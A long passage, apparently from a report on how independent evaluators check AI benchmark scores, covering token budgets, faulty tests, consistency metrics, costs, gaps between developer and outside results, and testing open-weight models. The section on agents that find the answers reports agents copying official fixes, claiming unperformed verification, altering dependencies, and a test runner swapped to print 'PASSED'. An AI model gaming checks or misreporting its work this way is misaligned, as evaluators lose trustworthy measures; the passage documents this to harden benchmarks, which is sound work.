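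The gains on the programming tests are small partly because of where the comparison starts. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the usual range, where most of that improvement had already happened. An evaluator who saves money by allowing only 1 million tokens would miss that improvement.

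HealthBench shows that more tokens don't always help. AISI suggests extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and least when it gets little feedback.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across hacking and programming tasks, AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed one simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

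The token budget affects forecasts as well as scores. Some forecasters track progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon for 80% success on its hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the larger budget, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Someone who saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

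METR (2026) notes that comparing agents at one fixed level of spending works well if their scores level off early, but is less useful if scores keep rising. Evaluators can instead test at several budgets and publish the whole curve, but this gets expensive. On its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings, so an evaluator pays up to twenty times as much for about four equal increases in the success rate.

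### Faulty scoring

A correct solution can fail a programming benchmark if the hidden tests are wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the task description. In one case, a model had to make a tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The hidden tests also required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

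The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Such faults also make contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the name that the tests require.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Scale AI then worked with Reflection AI on a repaired version. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks. After this review and an automated audit, 391 tasks were repaired and 89 discarded, together about two-thirds of the original 731. To check a rewritten task, a second engineer who had not seen the original solved it from the text alone.

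Some of the faults had raised scores instead of lowering them. One task required code to store and retrieve data, but its tests covered only error handling, so code that never stored anything could pass. Even sound tests can't check everything that matters to a programmer. METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers review AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that many fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

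When an AI model judges the answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rate by having another model check the answers too. Kelly and colleagues did this for every answer marked wrong and found that only 3% were arguably right.

### Agents that find the answers

An agent with a command line can sometimes look up the solution instead of working it out. A programming task usually comes with a copy of the project, which may include a record of later changes, including the official fix. If the agent can reach the internet, it may also find the fix on the project's website. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench and attracted a lot of attention before anyone noticed that it had read fixes from the project record.

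The most detailed measurements come from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the project records and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

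Those two figures imply that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the copied tasks anyway. If 63% of its successes had depended on copying, its score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14. Copying still distorts comparisons, because some models do it more than others. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so an evaluator who left the answers accessible would have overstated the progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

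The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Poolside, reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks the company used were open to this kind of copying. Agents can also pass tasks in other ways without doing the required work. In a case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an agent claimed to have verified an artwork's place on a list, although the web page it had fetched showed only the list's introduction.

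Evaluators have closed these routes one at a time. Epoch removes every record dated after the original bug report and allows no network access. CAIS hides the project records until scoring and blocks GitHub, which hosts most of the projects, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to get access. Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the server that runs the model. Even so, some agents altered stored copies of other software that their solution relied on, which could affect the tests without appearing in the submitted code. The researchers also showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED". They now copy only the agent's changes into a fresh environment and run the tests there.

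Sealing an environment also has drawbacks. Programmers normally use the internet, so a sealed test is a weaker measure of how an agent performs at work. Tests that need a network connection can break. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, although it estimates that this barely changes the scores.

### One success or success every time

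The same set of replies can produce very different scores, depending on what the evaluator counts as success. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. Over five tries:

- its single-try accuracy is 40%;
- the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%;
- the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or 1%.

Researchers write these measures as pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is useful when someone can easily check the answers, or when a single success is enough, as it is for a hacker trying to break into a system. Pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, matters more for a company that wants to automate a task without checking every result.

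Real tries are rarely independent across a whole benchmark. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 40% on all three measures. The gap between the measures therefore shows how much of a model's failure comes from inconsistency and how much from tasks it can't do at all.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures this gap with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked each of 18 models every question six times. They estimated the chance of four correct tries in a row as the share of possible groups of four replies that contained no mistake. If five of the six replies are right, single-try accuracy is 83%, but 5 of the 15 possible groups are free of mistakes,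 so the estimated chance of four correct tries in a row is 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family of four related questions, a model had to answer all four correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try but 29.4 points behind on families.

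If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families, since 0.978¹⁶ is 0.70. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

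These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so many of them would also fail to give 16 correct answers in a row. But the results do show that models a few points apart in single-try accuracy can differ much more in consistency.

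Average scores can also vary less between runs than the individual results do. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, only 79% of individual tests had the same outcome in all three runs, yet the models' overall scores hardly changed. One run may be enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but not to show whether a model can do a particular task reliably.

### What a full evaluation costs

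Agent benchmarks cost far more than question-and-answer tests, because every step of every task involves at least one more request to the model. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what one run of several benchmarks cost in June 2026 with a widely used scaffold called OpenHands:

| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
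|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $810 | $935 | $641 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $460 | $760 | $1,453 |
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $735 | $715 | $2,270 |

Running all five once costs about $2,700 to $5,700 per model. Running them five times, to average out some of the chance variation, would cost about $14,000 to $28,000. Comparing ten models, or trying several scaffolds and budgets, would multiply these figures again. Other agent tests are in the same range. *InferenceBench* (2026), for example, puts an outside researcher's cost of evaluating one new agent at roughly $70 to $1,650.

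The cost also depends heavily on the model. On one coding benchmark, the testing company Vals AI recorded scores of about 82% for both Inkling Small, at $0.13 per task, and Claude Opus 4.7, at $2.42. Cheap models make some independent testing affordable, but the most capable models, whose results attract the most interest, are often expensive.

Staff and machines add to the cost. CAIS needed 2.3 terabytes of software environments to run SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch says that problems with providers' APIs slow down hobbyists and academics most, because they have fewer people to fix them. New benchmarks cost still more. The host of an Epoch AI podcast put the cost of building the hardest ones in the millions of dollars, and developers sometimes pay for them, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. Even an expensive benchmark may not last. Epoch and METR designed MirrorCode to stay difficult through years of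 progress. In it, a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its code. Models solved many of its early tasks before it was released, and attempts at the hardest ones used up to a billion tokens each.

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks, but only if they don't need fine distinctions. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested several ways of choosing a small sample to stand in for a full benchmark. With 10 questions, no method could correctly order models 3.5 points apart at least 80% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test of about 12,000 questions. Telling similar models apart often took 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a carefully chosen one.

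Shi and colleagues instead save money on each task. Their software monitors an agent and stops it once success or failure looks nearly certain. On SWE-bench Verified, this avoided 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 points. But the software has to learn from earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark, so it can't be used on a new one, and its predictions may be wrong for an agent that works in an unfamiliar way.

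These savings don't change who can afford the most demanding tests. A university group or a hobbyist can run a question-and-answer benchmark, or run an agent benchmark once or twice on a few models. Testing the leading models repeatedly with tens of millions of tokens per task is largely limited to government institutes, well-funded organisations and the developers.

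## Comparing the result with the developer's figure

An evaluator's score for a model is rarely identical to the one its developer published. Before looking for a cause, the evaluator has to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### How much chance can explain

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-5 scored 84.5% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond when Epoch AI tested it. A single run at that level has a standard error of √(0.845 × 0.155 / 198), or about 2.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions, so a single result of 84.5% is compatible with an underlying score of anything from about 79% to 90%.

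Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and the rest from the model's inconsistency from one try to the next. Running the benchmark k times reduces only the error from inconsistency:

SE = √((B + W/k) / n)

Here W measures inconsistency as the average of q(1 − q) over all questions, where q is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. B is the variance of q across questions. With a single run, this formula reduces to the first one, because B + W equals p(1 − p).

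Suppose a model gets the same 80% of the questions right on every run, gets another 11% wrong on every run, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 9%. Its average is 84.5%, W is 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225, and B is about 0.1085. The standard error is 2.6 points for one run and 2.4 for the average of sixteen, and it can't fall below 2.3 however many runs the evaluator does. Reducing it further requires more questions, and halving the standard error takes four times as many.

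The error from the choice of questions matters to someone who wants to know how good the model is at science in general, but much less to an outsider checking a developer's score, because both scores come from the same 198 questions and the choice affects them equally. In the example, inconsistency alone gives a single run an error of √(0.0225 / 198), or 1.1 points, and the difference between two single runs has an error of 1.5 points. A gap of more than about 3 points would suggest a difference in the model or the test setup.

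### Eight developers on one benchmark

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with developers' figures for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each developer, it chose the best-performing model it had tested itself.

| Model | Published figure (%) | Epoch's result (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
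| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each of the eight differences by its standard error. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if this ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time by chance alone. The largest ratio was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

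The test was too weak to support that conclusion firmly. With a standard error of 2.2, a difference must reach 1.96 × 2.2, or 4.3 points, to be significant. OpenAI could therefore have added four points to GPT-5's score without failing the test. Epoch also treated the developers' figures as exact. If OpenAI's figure had the same standard error as Epoch's, the threshold would rise to about 6 points. The spread among Epoch's repeated runs would have been a better basis for the test, because it excludes the variation that comes from the choice of questions, which were the same for both sides.

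Six of the eight differences favoured the developer, and the average over all eight was 0.7 points. This is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin tossed eight times gives six or more heads about 14% of the time. The evidence is slightly stronger without Mistral Large, whose published figure came from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed, because six of the remaining seven differences favour the developer and the average rises to 1.1 points. Developers who try several settings and report the best result would produce a small bias of this kind, but seven models are too few to establish it.

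Larger gaps do occur on this benchmark. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Epoch blames differences in settings but couldn't identify which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. The comparison of eight models doesn't include this one because it uses Opus 4.1 to represent Anthropic.

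GPQA-Diamond is also among the easiest benchmarks to reproduce. The questions are multiple choice and the model needs no tools, so there are few settings on which a developer and an outsider could differ. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond is therefore weak evidence that their scores would agree on programming benchmarks, where changing the scaffold can move a score by more than ten points.

### Across many benchmarks

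Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so a reader usually has no second party's score to compare.

They flagged a disagreement whenever the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. How common disagreement looks depends on the unit:

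- About 900 pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from several parties, and 7.2% of these pairs contained at least one flagged disagreement.
- In 181 groups, several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric, and 94 of these groups, or 51.9%, were in disagreement.

The 7.2% is probably so low because many of the 900 pairs contain no two scores on the same metric. The 51.9% is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it doesn't mean that developers' claims fail half the time, because some of these comparisons don't include a developer's own score. In one flagged case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta made neither measurement. Llama 3.2 also comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

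The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, two runs that differ by two questions are 6.7 points apart and count as a disagreement, though variation in the model's answers between runs could easily produce that gap. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, a gap of four points is many times the standard error but counts as agreement.

Some of the disagreements may be false, because the software used to match benchmark names was right for only 77.4% of a sample of 200 and may have compared scores from different tests. But some gaps are real. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. That range is much larger than the standard error, which is at most 1.6 points.

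Readers can seldom trace such a gap to its cause, because 96.5% of the results omitted at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the output limit. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, Reuel and colleagues found that the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Only developers had reported scores for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, where the setup matters most, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

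A developer's announcement usually includes scores for rival models too, and these need separate checking. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64. Eight of the developers had rerun the rival models under one setup. Twenty-two had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, where the prompts, budgets and scaffolds may have differed. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. Two language models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quoted passages exist, but no person has checked the models' interpretations, so the counts are approximate.

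A developer may change the figures in an announcement after publishing it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it and republished it the same afternoon with some different scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. That tier has 41 unpublished problems, and the three figures match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. A score of 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so the changes are less significant than they look.

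OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run. It also noted in its announcement that the scores were the maximum at any level of effort. The conditions made a much larger difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive games. OpenAI listed 99.99%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with an especially powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. An outsider testing the same model could therefore confirm OpenAI's figure or fall 37 points short of it, depending on the harness.

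### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The gap that attracted the most attention concerned o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and released the following April. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored "a shade over 25%" in the demonstration on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025.

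Chance can't account for the gap. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points at 25%, and Epoch used 290, which gives 1.8 points at 10%. Even if the two sets shared no problems, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points, and the gap is four times that.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations for the difference: a more powerful scaffold at OpenAI, more computing on each problem, and a different set of problems. The model had also changed.

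**Model version.** Epoch's 10% came from a different model than the 25%. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the same model as the preview, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The company had tuned the released version for chat and other products and added the ability to read images. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, the preview had scored 76% at the lower of two computing budgets, while the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Part of that drop may be specific to these puzzles, because the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and OpenAI did not train the released model on it directly.

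**Computing budget.** ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) shows the effect of extra computing on a single model, the o3 preview. ARC Prize ran it with 6 and with 1,024 samples per task. The larger budget used about 172 times as much computing and raised the score from 76% to 88%. OpenAI indicated that the released o3 would have less computing available than the preview had.

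Epoch's own token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 Epoch raised its token budget for FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The limit is now 1 million, so in April o3 presumably had about 100,000. Other researchers later found that FrontierMath scores kept rising as the budget grew well past 1 million tokens.

**Benchmark version.** The change of problems could explain much of the gap only if o3 had solved almost none of the new ones, and nothing suggests that they were that much harder. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included those 180, and o3 had failed every problem that Epoch added, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. Epoch had moved ten problems to a public sample, which could lower this minimum by a few points.

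Both scores also come from a faulty version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors therefore probably lowered both of o3's scores, but there is no way to tell whether they widened the gap.

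OpenAI's December chart showed two scores for o3, one above 25% and one below 10%. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but the format of its earlier charts may explain it. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) points out that in the charts for o3's predecessor, o1, the solid part of each bar was the score for one attempt and the shaded part was the score for a majority vote over 64 attempts. In a majority vote, the model's most frequent answer counts as its only answer. A model that gives the right answer on 30% of attempts, and many different wrong answers on the rest, will usually fail on a single attempt, but its most frequent answer over 64 attempts will almost certainly be right.

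If o3's bars followed the same convention, Epoch's 10% should be compared with the figure below 10%, and the gap disappears. The 25% was probably a genuine result for a setup that customers could not buy. Elliot Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath at Epoch, wrote that Epoch didn't know what the higher scores meant but was "pretty sure" no publicly accessible method could reach them. Nobody has published a FrontierMath test that changed only the computing budget, only the scaffold or only the model, so we don't know how much each contributed to the difference.

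The gap for the smaller o3-mini is harder to explain. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use Python, and called the figure provisional. Epoch measured 11%, although its setup also lets the model run Python. A vote over many attempts can't explain the gap, since OpenAI's figure was for first attempts. The online essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* questions whether better elicitation could make so large a difference, because the model had gone in circles on competition problems for ninth-graders. Glazer replied that he had the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run, and that it was extremely long and the model caught its own mistakes fairly well. This points to the computing budget and the scaffold, though it doesn't rule out a difference in the problems.

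OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, so some readers suspected that it had trained its models on them. The low score for a single attempt is evidence that o3 was not trained on them, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well on the first try.

### When the score holds up but the claim does not

Academic researchers have also re-examined the conclusions that developers and other laboratories draw from their scores. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. In a 2024 paper, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez found that this percentile was about right only when compared with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July.

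Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays when compared with people taking the exam for the first time, and at about the 48th and the 15th when compared with those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were marked. The main problem was the group GPT-4 was compared with, so an evaluator who repeated the test through an API would have found nothing wrong with the multiple-choice result.

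Many papers have reported that reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers, greatly improves its mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues retested such methods under one standard setup and found modest improvements, far below what the papers had claimed. The gains from training on worked solutions held up better.

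Many of the original results relied on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions. If a model solves 30% of them, its score on a single run has a standard error of more than 8 points, so a laboratory that compares one run before training with one run after can easily mistake luck for progress. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores changed with the random seed, the prompt format and the hardware. Their retest covered research methods, not the flagship models that companies sell, so it doesn't show that commercial claims are equally unreliable.

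### Explaining a gap

An evaluator whose result differs from the developer's can work through the possible causes in order, starting with the cheapest to check:

1. Look for failures in the independent run. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, 8 of 48 problems ran into API errors, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. Had it solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Leaving out missing answers can mislead in the other direction. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 puzzles and got 82% of them right, but the easier puzzles tended to come back first. Counting the missing ones as wrong would give about 30%.

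2. Compare the gap with the chance error. If both sides used the same questions, repeated runs show how much the score varies by itself. If the developer published a single run on a short test, even a gap of several points may need no further explanation.

3. Save a dated copy of the developer's announcement and read the footnotes. The headline figure may be a majority vote or the best result at any effort level, and the same chart may contain a lower figure that matches the independent test.

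4. Confirm that both scores belong to the same model. A preview, a version tuned for a public ranking and the version on sale can all carry the same name.

5. Check the version of the benchmark and the exact set of problems. If the sets differ, a bound like the one for o3 shows how much of the gap the change could explain.

6. Match the token budget, tools, prompt and scaffold as closely as the public API allows, changing one at a time so that any movement in the score has a single cause. If the developer used a setting that customers can't buy, the evaluator can still test at several smaller budgets and see whether the scores are heading towards the developer's figure.

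7. Find out who could have seen the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the benchmark's core. For public tests, *Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing scores on problems from before and after the end of a model's training data. DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did much worse on programming puzzles from the site LeetCode that appeared after their release or training cutoff. The later problems may be few, so this comparison has its own chance error.

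8. Separate the score from the claim built on it. The developer may have copied a rival's score from a test with other settings, compared the model with an unusual group of people or, as with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, reported benchmarks on which the model looked better than it did on a wider set.

9. Ask the developer for the missing settings and, if possible, the model's answers to each question. If a gap remains and the developer won't supply them, the evaluator can report that the figure could not be reproduced. Calling it inflated requires more: evidence that the developer's own stated setup gives a lower score, or that the announcement presented a result from special conditions as what customers would get.

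## Testing an open-weight model on one's own hardware

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware instead of trusting another company to run it properly. CAISI does this with Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

### What the weights add

A downloaded model doesn't change. The developer can update or withdraw the version it sells, but the evaluator can still run the old copy years later, on tests that didn't exist when the model came out. In November 2025, CAISI compared the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss and three older DeepSeek models on the same eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the original DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, scored 25.4% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2%. The developers' own announcements would have been a poor basis for this comparison, because each developer uses its own scaffold.

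An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can also keep its private test questions there. CAISI does this when it tests V4 Pro on PortBench, a held-out benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. But CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs, so it has to send PortBench tasks to someone else's computers to test them.

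An evaluator with the weights can also modify the model, which can bring out further abilities or remove its refusals. CAISI didn't modify the models it tested, so its scores don't measure what a modified version could do.

An evaluator can learn little from a model's weights about how it was made. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) quotes the Stanford computer scientist James Landay, who warns that "open weight" does not mean "open source", since the developer may keep the training data secret. An evaluator who has the weights therefore can't rule out that the training data included the test questions.

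### What running the model costs

The largest open-weight models need a lot of memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the servers still have to hold the whole model in memory. DeepSeek stores most of the weights as 4-bit numbers, so they take up about 800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need ten at the same precision.

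A group with less hardware could run V4 Flash, a version with 284 billion parameters, but it isn't always a good substitute for V4 Pro. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash scores two points lower than V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond (88.1% against 90.1%), but 11 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

An evaluator who runs the model can also make the same mistakes a provider could. New models often need new serving software, and V4 Pro handles long texts in an unusual way that other companies' software has to reproduce. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

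Testing can also be delayed because developers sometimes open the API before they publish the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. It put the successor, K3.1 Pro, on its API on 24 October and promised those weights by 4 November. Until the weights were published, customers could test K3.1 Pro through the API but couldn't confirm that it was the model Moonshot would publish, so Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, overstated the problem in writing that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures. Moonshot had also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports, so the published weights may not show what the company can build.

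Many evaluators use an API even when they could download the model. DeepSeek left gaps in its own comparison because the APIs for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were too busy to respond, although both models are open-weight.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Its benchmarks, fixed in advance, covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud servers with H200 and B200 chips. It followed the developer's recommendations for temperature, system prompt, context length and output limit, and set the model to its maximum reasoning effort.

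CAISI then checked this setup for mistakes by comparing its GPQA-Diamond score with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, and CAISI got 90.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The match makes a serious configuration error unlikely, at least for single questions. It is weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where a fault may appear only after many steps.

For the agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a fixed budget of "weighted tokens", calculated as all output tokens plus 23% of new input tokens and 2% of total input tokens. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million new ones. Its total input comes to 20 million tokens because each request repeats the conversation so far. It has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million for PortBench and for CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-bench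 Verified.

The main results, in percent, were:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own figure for V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive | 71 | 46 | 32 | None |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 80.6 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | None |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | None |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 90.1 |
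| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79 | 63 | 46 | None |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | None |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | None |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | None |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and estimated the full score from those.

### From scores to a single scale

To combine these results, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed for exams. Here the models take the place of the students and the benchmark tasks take the place of the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

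p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only the strongest models solve get a high difficulty, and models that solve them get a high ability. Not every model has to attempt every task, so CAISI could combine results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older benchmarks that it no longer runs on new models.

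The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

Dividing two models' odds of solving the same task cancels out the task's difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds.

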